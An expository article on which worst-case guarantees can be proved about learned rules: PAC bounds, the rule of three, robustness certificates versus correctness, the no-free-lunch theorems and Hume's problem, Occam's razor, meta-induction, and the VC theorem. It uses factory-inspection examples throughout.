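# Worst-case guarantees for learned generalizations: which properties can be proved

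## What a guarantee on a generalization says

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from a limited number of examples instead of receiving the rule from a programmer. Generalization is the step from those examples to cases the program has never seen. Engineers mostly judge it by testing, but learning theorists prove guarantees about it. A guarantee is a theorem that, under stated assumptions, a learned rule errs at no more than a stated rate or never makes a stated kind of error. It is worst-case if it holds even in the least favorable situation the assumptions allow.

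### Basic terms

A factory might want a program to sort metal parts into sound and faulty. An example consists of one part's measurements (the input) and the correct answer (the label). The learner outputs a rule, called a hypothesis, which it chooses from a set called the hypothesis class. If thickness is the only measurement, a natural class is the set of all intervals. Each hypothesis then classifies a part as sound if its thickness lies between two limits, and the learner chooses the limits.

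A problem is realizable if some hypothesis in the class makes no errors. Real problems often aren't realizable. For example, two parts of equal thickness may differ in soundness. Theorists then use the agnostic setting, which assumes nothing about how the data relate to the class. As Dughmi (2025) explains in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, this setting measures the learner's error only relative to that of the best hypothesis in the class.

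A loss is a number that scores a single prediction, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a hypothesis is its average loss on new inputs from a given distribution, here the mix of parts that comes off the production line. With 0/1 loss, the risk is the error rate. The distribution is unknown, and the factory has only a sample from it. Most of the theory assumes that this sample is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every example comes from the same distribution and does not depend on the others. A slowly wearing tool would break this assumption, because the mix of parts would change over time.

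The last two terms stand for small numbers. The error level ε is the highest risk that still counts as success. The confidence level δ is the probability that an unlucky sample leads to failure, which the learner has to keep small. A learner usually needs both allowances because a finite random sample always misses some details of its source and is occasionally badly unrepresentative. The standard model is therefore called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

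### Worst case over worlds, samples or inputs

How a hypothesis performs depends on the world (the distribution and the true rule behind the labels), on the training sample, and on the input that comes next. A complete guarantee specifies how it ranges over each of them. The PAC guarantee for realizable problems reads:

For every distribution D and every true rule f in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, the learned hypothesis h satisfies Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, where x is a new input drawn from D.

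A PAC guarantee holds for the worst-case distribution, with high probability over samples, but it bounds only the average error over inputs. When Dughmi describes PAC guarantees as holding "in the worst case over distributions of interest", "worst case" refers only to the distribution. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the worst part on a production line, though a manager might read "worst-case guarantee" that way. Papernot and colleagues (2016) point out in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that predictions on inputs from low-probability regions can be far from the truth while measured accuracy stays high.

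Other combinations are possible, and one is older than the standard model. Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, usually credited with introducing PAC learning, defined a different model, as Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* Valiant's learner receives only positive examples (sound parts, say) but can also ask whether any input it chooses is positive. With probability 1 − δ, its hypothesis must accept no negative inputs and reject at most a share ε of the positive ones. The guarantee is therefore worst-case over inputs for false acceptances and average-case for false rejections.

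For intervals, a simple learner does this by outputting the smallest interval that contains every sound part in the sample. If the true rule is an interval, the learned interval lies inside it and so never accepts a faulty part. This is certain for every distribution, sample and future part. The only possible errors are rejections of sound parts near the two ends of the true interval. To bound these errors, we mark off a strip at each end that holds a share ε/2 of the sound parts. If the sample contains a part from each strip, the learned interval rejects at most a share ε of the sound parts. A sample of n sound parts misses a given strip with probability (1 − ε/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn/2), so it misses at least one strip with probability at most 2e^(−εn/2). This bound falls to δ once n reaches (2/ε)·ln(2/δ), which is 738 sound parts for ε = 1% and δ = 5%.

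Not every class is as easy as intervals. Suppose inputs have 30 yes/no attributes, and the class contains the rule "every input is positive" and all the rules of the form "every input is positive except this one". This class is easy for a PAC learner, which outputs "every input is positive" unless the exception appears in the sample, as it very probably will if it is common enough to matter. Valiant's learner must avoid accepting the exception even if it almost never occurs. There are 2³⁰ inputs (about 1.07 billion), positive examples never include the exception, and each question rules out only one candidate. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for classes like this one, no learner can meet Valiant's requirement with a number of examples and questions that grows only polynomially with the number of attributes.

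Even "for every distribution" can be read in two ways. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, observe that the PAC guarantee lets the worst distribution change with the sample size, whereas a real data source stays the same as the sample grows. Suppose that two candidate rules disagree on only one type of part, which makes up a share q of production, and that the learner starts with the wrong rule. Its error stays at q until such a part appears, so its expected error after n examples is q(1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, the expected error after a thousand examples is about 0.00004%. The worst q for that sample size is about 0.1%, which gives an expected error of 0.037%, some 850 times higher. The expected error falls exponentially with n for each fixed q, but the worst case over all q falls only in proportion to 1/n. The PAC figure is therefore pessimistic about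 most actual sources, but the factory can compute it without knowing q.

### Procedures and finished models

The figure of 738 parts can be calculated before any parts are measured. It describes a learning procedure, and the 5% is the share of training runs whose hypothesis fails to meet the error level. After a particular run, we can't tell from the theorem whether its hypothesis meets that level.

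A certificate is a checkable proof that one particular trained model has a stated property. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) makes a related distinction between PAC guarantees, which give confidence before training that learning is worth attempting, and assurance about the output of training, which does not require a PAC-learnable class. Practitioners often train without any guarantee on the procedure, and they can still examine the trained model.

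A certificate can be false if the program that issues it has a bug. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a flaw in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, a program meant to confirm that small changes to an input leave a network's answer unchanged. When two of the network's output scores were equal, the program discarded both when looking for the second-highest score. On a toy network whose answer switches at input 0, it certified the answer at 0 as stable under changes of any size, although even the smallest decrease in the input changes the answer.

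### No failures in n cases

The simplest guarantee about a finished model requires no theory of the hypothesis class. The factory keeps n examples out of training and runs the finished hypothesis on them. If it makes no errors, its true error rate p may still be above zero, but a high p would make that result unlikely. The hypothesis gets one random case right with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

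If a system makes no errors on n test cases, we can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 3/n, because any higher rate would produce an error-free test less than 5% of the time. With 3,000 cases, the bound is about 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. Supporting a bound of one in a million at 95% confidence would take about three million cases without an error.

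Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper addressed to surgeons, credits it to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983, and warns against calling an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the practical question of how thoroughly anyone looked for failures. If inspectors notice only half of the errors, a record of n cases with no noticed errors bounds the rate of noticeable errors at 3/n and the rate of all errors at 6/n.

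The bound holds for every distribution and for any kind of hypothesis, including a neural network that nobody understands. But it requires the factory's test cases to be independent and drawn from the distribution on which the hypothesis will be used, and the hypothesis must be fixed before anyone looks at them. Choosing among many candidates by their test results violates the last condition. Suppose that 20 models each have a true error rate of 0.1%, and that each is tested on its own 3,000 cases. Each model has about a 5% chance of making no errors, so the chance that at least one makes none is about 64%. If the factory reports only that model, its claim of 95% confidence is not justified.

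Even a properly run test does not establish which inputs the hypothesis gets wrong. If one part in 2,000 has an unusual coating and the hypothesis gets every coated part wrong but all others right, the overall error rate is 0.05%, well within the bound, and about 22% of 3,000-case tests would contain no coated part. The guarantee is marginal, which means it bounds the average error over all parts. It does not give a customer who buys only coated parts the conditional guarantee they need, which would bound the error for that group separately.

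The bound also no longer applies if the source of the data changes. If a new contract raises the coated share to 20% of production, the error rate of the same hypothesis rises from 0.05% to 20%, though the old test result is still correct for the old mix.

### Stable and wrong

A proof can establish some properties for every input in a region, which sampling cannot do. The property researchers most often prove about neural networks is robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a classifier as robust at an input x, for a chosen radius, if every input within that distance of x receives the same prediction as x. This definition does not involve the true label, so a hypothesis that accepts every part is robust at every input and for every radius, even though it is wrong about every faulty part. Brau and colleagues write that a robust model that is confidently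 wrong at x stays confidently wrong throughout the neighborhood. Certifying correctness would require access to the true answer at prediction time, and in their judgment "no current paradigm comes close".

If a model is robust around an input x and agrees with the human label for x, it is correct on the whole neighborhood only if the true label is also constant there. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show how that can fail. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing 20 pixels can turn a "3" into what people read as a "5", but an overly stable model still classifies the image as a "3".

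Tramèr and colleagues attacked several image classifiers, including one with a proven guarantee. For 87% of the test images, the guarantee was that the model would give the right label after any alteration that changed no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered 100 images within that limit and asked people to label the results. The model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, the model's agreement with people fell to 12%. The proof was mathematically correct, but its specification, the statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, wrongly assumed that no change within the limit could alter which digit an image showed.

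A smaller limit helps. The automated alterations changed people's reading of 21% of the images at a limit of 0.3, compared with 37% at 0.4. A better measure of distance would also help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that is always consistent with the true classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

### The problem as Ilievski and colleagues state it

In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, which compares how people and machines generalize, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2025) also identify an open problem in the gap between robustness and correctness. They note that the established mathematical theories cover data from the training distribution, and that no guarantees are available for other data in the general case. For neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules, they consider it crucial to define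 provable generalization properties, "including worst-case bounds". Recent work bounds how robust such systems are to disturbances in the input, but they write that verifying correctness "instead of just robustness" is still "an unaddressed problem".

A driving example in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), the work cited for the robustness bounds, illustrates the gap. One network detects red lights and cars ahead, and another selects whether to brake or accelerate. A logical rule requires braking if there is a red light or a car in front. The method computes how far small changes to the camera image can lower the probability that the two networks' outputs satisfy the rule. But the rule depends on whether the first network detects a red light. If that network misses a real one, and does so with the same confidence in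 every nearby image, the rule can be satisfied in all of them while the car accelerates through the junction.

"Unaddressed" is too strong if correctness means only that a system obeys a formal specification. Manginas and colleagues themselves list earlier methods that verify the behavior of hybrid systems, including networks controlled by a logical program. The word is accurate if correctness means that the output must be right about the world given only a raw image, which is harder to guarantee. Nobody has a specification for checking that, because a formula that picked out exactly the images containing a red light would already be a perfect detector.

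## Why nothing can be guaranteed without assumptions

Nobody can write down a formula for images that contain a red light, so a program has to learn from examples, and examples alone don't determine the answer for any new image. A guarantee about new cases therefore needs an assumption that connects them to the examples. The no-free-lunch theorems formalize this in an averaged version and a worst-case version, which need different premises.

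### Three breakfasts

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) begins with an example in which someone predicts, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A prediction method must give a prediction for seven situations (one before the first day, two after one day and four after two days), so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods. Some look sensible, such as expecting the same as yesterday, while others look perverse, such as always expecting a change.

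Each of the 128 methods makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. This is because, whatever a method predicts on a given morning, one of the two outcomes makes it right and the other makes it wrong. Each history therefore produces a different pattern of right and wrong predictions, and the eight histories cover all eight possible patterns. Changing the method changes only which history produces which pattern, so every method has an average error rate of 1/2 over the eight histories.

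### The averaged theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved a similar result for classification. Suppose that parts have three yes/no attributes, which makes eight kinds of part, and that the sample shows the labels of six kinds. The other two kinds can have four combinations of labels. Any hypothesis gets both right in one of the four, one right in two of them, and neither right in the last, so its average error on the unseen kinds is 1/2. The general theorem reads:

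If all worlds are equally probable, every learner has an expected error of 1/2 on inputs outside its sample, whatever the sample is.

Learning theorists usually define risk over all inputs, including those the learner has already seen. Including the seen inputs often makes a negligible difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the difference at less than about one in a million when there are 40 yes/no attributes, all combinations are equally frequent, and the learner has fewer than a million examples.

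Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the learner that does best on held-out data, would then be no more justified than choosing the one that does worst.

The key premise is a uniform distribution over worlds. If all labelings are equally probable, each label is an independent toss of a fair coin, so the labels in the sample carry no information about the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, like several earlier critics, object that this premise amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

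The breakfast result depends on the assumption that all eight histories are equally likely. Suppose the methods and possible histories stay the same, but each number of tasty days from 0 to 3 has probability 1/4, shared equally among the histories with that number. Three tasty days in a row then have probability 1/4 instead of 1/8, as do three bad ones, and each mixed history has probability 1/12. Someone who guesses "tasty" on the first day and then expects the same as yesterday now has an expected error rate of about 39%, compared with about 61% for someone who always expects a change.

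Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, rejects this criticism. He writes that he uses the theorems only to compare learners, and that they do not assume a uniform distribution governs the universe. A critic who points out only that the real world is not uniform hasn't said which nonuniform distribution is right, and so has given no reason to prefer any particular learner. Wolpert has a second theorem, which averages over all priors (probability distributions over worlds) instead of over all worlds. If learner A beats learner B under some priors, it does correspondingly worse under the others.

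But the second theorem has much the same premise as the first. A learner's expected error is linear in the prior, so averaging uniformly over all priors gives the same result as using the uniform prior, which lies at their center. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue less formally that any doubt about how to weight worlds applies equally to how to weight priors. They think it is up to Wolpert to justify either weighting. They accept that pure mathematics can't show that a learner will do well on unseen cases, but this is a much weaker claim than that all learners are equally good.

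### The worst-case theorem

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a version that doesn't assign probabilities to worlds:

For any learner that predicts yes/no labels, and any sample size less than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution under which some rule makes no errors but the learner can still do badly. With probability at least 1/7 over samples from that distribution, the learner's hypothesis has a risk of at least 1/8.

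Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, has since published a computer-checked proof.

The proof uses 2m equally probable inputs. A sample of m examples contains at most half of them. On the inputs missing from the sample, right and wrong answers are equally common across all possible labelings, as in the breakfast example, so the learner's average error there is 1/2. The missing inputs make up at least half of the distribution, so the average risk is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least one labeling must therefore give the learner an expected risk of 1/4 or more, and the proof takes that labeling as the rule f.

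The last step is to turn the expected risk into a probability. Let p be the probability that the risk is at least 1/8. The risk is at most 1 when this happens and below 1/8 otherwise, so the expected risk is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this bound to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

Suppose a factory describes its parts by 20 yes/no attributes, which gives 1,048,576 possible kinds of part. Even if it collects 500,000 labeled examples, for every learner there is some noiseless rule and some mix of parts for which at least 14% of training runs end with an error rate of 12.5% or more. The true figures are worse because random draws repeat. When m examples are drawn at random from 2m inputs, and m is large, the sample misses about 61% of the inputs, so the average error rate is about 30%.

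This proof also averages over labelings, but only to show that a bad one exists, so it doesn't assume that all labelings are equally probable. It therefore reaches a weaker conclusion, that no learner succeeds everywhere, though some may still be better than others. If a learner fails when the true labeling is f, a learner that always outputs f does perfectly there. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also cite results by Gordon Belot on predicting sequences. Under some definitions of success, every method can be improved on by another that succeeds wherever the first does and in further cases too, so no method is best.

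The theorem is compatible with the earlier guarantee for intervals, where 738 sound parts were enough for any distribution. The theorem's proof requires that the true rule could label the 2m inputs in any way, and an interval can't do that. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the true rule is an interval.

If the set of inputs is infinite, no sample is large enough for a PAC guarantee for the class of all rules. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, considers weaker guarantees. One is achievable if the required sample size can depend on both the unknown distribution and the rule with which the learner competes, but not if it can depend only on the rule. Nearest-neighbor methods, which label an input by looking at the most similar examples, can approach the lowest possible risk on every distribution. But they may do so arbitrarily slowly, so the guarantee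 gives no information about the risk at any particular sample size. If the inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even a learner that memorizes its examples and answers "no" to everything else meets this standard.

### Hume's problem

In the 18th century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why we expect bread to nourish us tomorrow just because it always has. He argued that all such reasoning assumes that nature is uniform, so that cases we haven't observed resemble those we have. Logic can't establish this assumption, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change. Experience can't establish it either, because an argument from past uniformity to future uniformity already relies on it. Hume concluded that we make this inference out of habit and that no argument supports it.

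Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the no-free-lunch theorems correspond only to the part of this argument about logic. The theorems show that a given method fails in some possible worlds, but not whether experience could give us reason to think that we live in a better one. Within that part, however, they go further than Hume. The worst-case theorem already assumes a kind of uniformity, since all examples come from one unchanging distribution and the labels contain no noise, and the learner can still fail.

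The philosopher Elliott Sober found a gap in Hume's reasoning. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. A factory that predicts from a metal part's thickness whether it is sound relies on a claim about metal parts, not on the uniformity of nature as a whole. This replaces Hume's circle with a regress, since the claim about metal parts rests on earlier observations, which needed assumptions of their own. Still, engineers can examine a claim about metal parts, whereas the uniformity of nature is hard even to state precisely.

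### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply this local view to machine learning. The theorems treat a learner as a function that turns data into a hypothesis, but many standard methods also need a model, which expresses what the user is willing to assume. Empirical risk minimization, for example, takes a sample and a hypothesis class and outputs the hypothesis in that class with the fewest errors on the sample. We can therefore ask whether the method makes good use of the class it receives, but it is a mistake to ask whether the method by itself suits the world.

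A method that picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on n i.i.d. examples, from a class of N hypotheses, has an expected risk that exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the class by at most √(ln N / 2n), whatever the distribution. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, this is 1.9 percentage points. The opposite method picks the hypothesis with the most errors, and by the same proof its expected risk is within 1.9 points of the worst in the class. If the best hypothesis has a risk of 2% and the worst 60%, the first method has an expected risk of at most 3.9% and the second at least 58.1%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore reject the idea that the two methods are equally justified.

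This result is consistent with the averaged theorem, which gives both methods an error of 1/2. When nearly all inputs are unseen, the two results together imply that, under the uniform distribution over worlds, the best of the 1,000 hypotheses has an average risk of at least about 48% and the worst has an average risk of at most about 52%. The methods come out equal because even the best hypothesis in the class is, on average, barely better than guessing.

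The justification is conditional. If the class contains a good hypothesis, the method can be expected to find one that is nearly as good, but the theory gives no reason to believe that the class contains one. The bound also assumes i.i.d. data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that anyone who tries to justify these assumptions soon leaves machine learning and returns to Hume's problem.

Deep learning is a difficult case. A large neural network can represent practically any function, so choosing the class of all such networks assumes very little. Many of these networks fit the training data perfectly, and the important assumption lies in which of them the training procedure tends to find. Engineers don't state this assumption separately, which makes it hard to examine.

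### A defense of Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2023), in an earlier paper also titled *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, derives a version of it from these relative guarantees, without assuming that the world is simple. Empirical risk minimization has a distribution-free guarantee only if the class has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how freely a class can fit arbitrary labels. So anyone who wants the guarantee should express their prior knowledge as a simple class, if they can.

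The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected that such guarantees are useful only if someone picks a small class in advance and it happens to contain a good hypothesis. In his words, the results "give no guidance as to how to select" the class. Sterkenburg agrees, but replies that people never start from nothing, and that the argument is advice on how to proceed from what they already believe. The advice therefore needs the words "if they can". Without them, it would be to choose a class with a single hypothesis, which leaves nothing to learn. The argument doesn't apply where people know too little to narrow down the class.

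Simplicity in this sense describes a class of rules, unlike everyday simplicity, which can describe a single rule. A class of only ten rules is simple even if each rule is very complicated. The class of sine curves is extremely complex, even though the curves differ from one another in only one number, because they can fit arbitrarily large sets of labels.

In the 2026 paper, Sterkenburg extends the defense to methods that search through an infinite series of increasingly rich classes and add a penalty for richness to the training error. The user must choose how to arrange the classes. For example, favoring straight boundaries over curved ones gives a tighter bound if a straight boundary turns out to be best, and a looser one if it doesn't. Other arrangements have the same kind of guarantee, and the theory doesn't determine which arrangement is right.

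### Meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has tried to answer Hume without choosing a model. His method, meta-induction, tracks how well the available prediction methods have done and combines their predictions, giving more weight to the more successful ones. In the long run, its success rate comes close to that of the best available method on every possible sequence of events, so the result requires no probability distribution.

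Copying whichever method has been right most often so far would not be enough, because the forecaster could be wrong every day. Suppose one method is right on even days and another on odd days, and the forecaster copies the first when they are tied. On day 1 the forecaster copies the first method, which is wrong. On day 2 the second method is ahead, so the forecaster copies it, and now it is wrong. The scores are tied again, and the cycle repeats. After 100 days each method has been right 50 times, and the forecaster has never been right. A forecaster who spreads the weight over both methods and shifts it gradually avoids this.

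The averaged theorem still holds here. If all sequences are weighted equally, meta-induction is right half the time on average, like every other method. But the theorem compares only the methods' averages, so one method may be slightly worse than another on many sequences and far better on a few. Wolpert therefore counts Schurz's result as a "free lunch".

He denies that it solves Hume's problem. Conventional Bayesian decision theory ranks methods by their expected results under a prior, and on that view a guarantee of staying close to the best rival is no reason to prefer a method. He adds that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and seldom switch, so the guarantee has little bearing on what they do. The first objection won't persuade someone who doubts that we are entitled to any prior, and the second concerns only the use of the guarantee. A more basic limitation is that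 meta-induction is only as good as the methods it can draw on, so it fails if they all fail. The guarantee also applies only to long-run totals, not to any particular prediction.

Schurz also favors the prior from the second breakfast calculation, which spreads probability evenly over the number of tasty days. Wolpert objects that statistical physics uses a uniform distribution over patterns with great success in thousands of experiments. But that success is evidence from experience, so it can't settle what we may assume before we have any experience.

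### Data that favor simple rules

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) tests the uniform premise against real data using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Few strings have a program much shorter than themselves. If a dataset's labels were random bits, the chance that a program at least 21 bits shorter than the labels could output them would be at most about one in a million.

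A trained network can be used to compress a dataset's labels. If it gives the correct label a probability of 90%, that label takes about 0.15 bits to store, but the total must also include the network and the decoding program. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of most of their tabular datasets, and of two standard image collections, to far less than the size of a plain list, so those labels are almost certainly not random.

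Goldblum and colleagues also find that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. The language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that require longer formulas, and even untrained language models produced simple sequences more often than chance would. Networks designed for images did well on tabular data such as airline delays, and a compression-based bound accounted for most of that performance. They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems are not directly relevant to building models, because real problems share a structure that a single flexible learner can exploit.

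This is strong evidence that the uniform premise is false for the datasets people work with. The worst-case theorem is unaffected, since it needs only one bad world. The evidence also doesn't answer Hume, because the step from past datasets to the next one is itself an inference from experience, and people tend to collect data in which they expect to find a pattern. Simplicity itself also poses a difficulty because, as Sterkenburg notes, the length of a hypothesis depends on the language that describes it. For any hypothesis that is short in one language, someone can design another language in which it is long.

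A learner can miss a rare exception even if the true rule is simple. In the earlier class of rules with at most one exception among 2³⁰ inputs, identifying the exception adds only about 30 bits to the description. But a learner that prefers short descriptions will still leave it out until it appears in the data.

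## Guarantees that hold for every data distribution

If the true rule belongs to a known class, a PAC guarantee can hold for every data distribution. A class is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ, some number of i.i.d. examples is enough to achieve a risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution and whichever rule in the class is true.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, also required the learner to run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Some classes apparently don't meet this requirement. A modest sample is enough to pick out a good hypothesis, but nobody knows how to find it in a reasonable time.

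### Counting the rules

Suppose a factory records 20 yes/no attributes of each part, and a part is sound if it meets a fixed list of requirements, such as "coated, not cracked and not magnetic". Logicians call such a rule a conjunction. For each attribute, the rule can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the attribute, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, conjunctions.

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes a simple learner for this class. It starts with all 40 possible requirements, a yes and a no for each attribute, and deletes every requirement that some sound part in the sample fails to meet. The remaining requirements form the hypothesis. The learner never deletes a requirement of the true rule, because every sound part meets them all. The hypothesis is therefore at least as strict as the true rule and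 never accepts a faulty part. It also accepts every sound part in the sample, so it classifies the whole sample correctly.

To see how it does on new parts, consider a hypothesis with a risk above ε. It gets a random part right with probability less than 1 − ε, and m independent parts all right with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). That would settle the matter for a hypothesis fixed in advance, as in the rule of three. But the learner chooses its hypothesis after seeing the sample, and among billions of candidates a bad one might fit by luck. The union bound covers this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any bad hypothesis in a class H fits the whole sample is at most |H|·e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. This is no more than δ if

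m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the conjunctions, with ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives (21.97 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 500 examples. A conjunction with a risk above 5% has less than about a 7 in a trillion chance of fitting 500 random examples. Even if all 3.5 billion conjunctions had a risk that high, the chance that any of them fits would be only about 2.5%.

The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. Going from 20 attributes to 40 makes the class 3.5 billion times larger but raises the required sample only to about 940. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes about 220 more examples. Accuracy has a larger effect, because lowering the error level from 5% to 0.5% multiplies the whole sample by ten.

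Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues prove the bound in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* for any learner whose hypothesis comes from the class and fits the sample, no matter how the learner finds it. Servedio points out that the sample size grows in proportion to the number of bits needed to specify a rule. At an error level of 5%, each bit adds about 14 examples. If the true rule can be specified in 1,000 bits, about 14,000 examples are enough, however intricate the rule is.

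If the learner could not assume that the true rule is a conjunction, the class would have to contain all 2^1,048,576 ways to label the possible kinds of part. The formula would then give a sample size of about 14.5 million, although there are only about a million kinds.

### Infinite classes

The formula doesn't help if the class is infinite, and even the class of threshold rules, which accept a part if its thickness is below some limit, is infinite. Yet Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough to learn this class, which is 74 when ε and δ are 5%. So few are enough because most thresholds label a sample in the same way as many others. If a sample contains m parts of different thicknesses, a rule's labels depend only on how many of the parts are thinner than its limit, so the infinitely many rules produce just m + 1 different labelings.

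The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis turned this observation into a general measure, the VC dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules can label that set in every possible way. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size.

Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single part either way, but with two parts, no threshold accepts the thicker one and rejects the thinner one. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval can accept the thinnest and thickest of three parts while rejecting the one in between. Blumer and colleagues use the example of a man of "medium build", whose weight and height each lie between two limits. This rule defines a rectangle. Rectangles have a VC dimension of 4, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest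 and lowest of any five points also contains the fifth.

The VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters for thresholds (one), intervals (two) and rectangles (four), but it can be infinite even for rules with a single parameter. The sine curves from the discussion of Occam's razor are an example. Each rule accepts x if sin(θx) is positive, and θ is the only parameter. Suppose the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 are labeled yes, no and yes. Setting θ = 101π produces these labels, because sin(10.1π) is positive, sin(1.01π) is negative and sin(0.101π) is positive. The digits of 101 encode the labels. To reject the first input as well, we add 10 and use 111π, and to reject the third, we add 1,000. With more digits, the same method gives any labels to any number of inputs of this kind, so the VC dimension is infinite.

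The trick requires unlimited precision. A computer that stores θ in 64 bits can represent at most 2⁶⁴ sine rules, so by the formula for finite classes, about 950 examples are enough. But the bound holds only if one of those rules is the true one.

Counting the rules in a class can also make the class look harder to learn than it is. Many classifiers compare a weighted sum of the attributes with a cutoff. For 20 yes/no attributes, there are at least 2¹⁹⁰ such rules, but their VC dimension is at most 21.

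### The VC theorem

Apart from a technical condition on some infinite classes, Blumer and colleagues proved that:

A class of yes/no rules is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

One direction follows from the no-free-lunch theorem. If the class shatters a set of 2m inputs, every labeling of that set matches some rule in the class. Assuming that the true rule is in the class therefore doesn't exclude any labeling, so the theorem applies to any learner with m examples. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters such a set for every m, so no sample size is enough.

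The other direction needs a way to apply the union bound to an infinite class. The proof uses a second, hypothetical sample of m examples. A hypothesis with risk above ε will probably make at least εm/2 errors on it. If we pool the two samples and split them again at random, the chance that all of those errors land in the second half is at most 2^(−εm/2). Only the labels of the 2m pooled examples matter, so we can count labelings instead of hypotheses. By Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d labelings of m inputs once m exceeds d + 1. This grows only as a power of m, while the chance of such a split falls exponentially, so a large enough sample makes the union bound as small as we like.

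For intervals, 1,100 examples make a pool of 2,200 and about 2.4 million labelings. With ε at 5%, each bad labeling passes unnoticed with probability at most 2^(−27.5). Adding this up over all the labelings, and doubling to allow for the word "probably" above, gives about 2.6%. The strip argument for intervals needs only 148 examples for 95% confidence; the general proof needs more because it covers every class.

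Data compression gives another way to prove a bound. A learner for intervals can keep only the thinnest and thickest sound parts in its sample and still reconstruct the labels of the rest. A sample of 300 has about 45,000 subsets of at most two parts, and each subset determines one hypothesis. The remaining examples, at least 298 of them, provide a fresh test of that hypothesis. A hypothesis with a risk above 5% labels them all correctly with a probability of less than 0.95²⁹⁸, so the chance that any such hypothesis does so is at most about 1%. *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) proved that every class with a finite VC dimension d allows compression to a size that does not depend on the sample size, although its bound on that size grows exponentially with d.

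### How many examples

Blumer and colleagues show that, for a class of VC dimension d, any hypothesis in the class that fits the sample has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least the larger of (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε). If ε is at most 1/8 and δ is at most 1%, every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples for some distribution. With a VC dimension of 1,001, an error level of 5% and a confidence of 99%, the upper bound is about 1.28 million examples and the lower bound is 625.

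The proof of the lower bound uses a distribution that makes most of a shattered set rare. For example, one input in a shattered set of 1,001 can have a probability of 60%, with the other 40% divided equally among the remaining thousand. A sample of 625 contains about 250 draws from the rare inputs, so on average at least 750 of them are missing from it. The learner can only guess their labels, so its average error rate is at least 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 15%.

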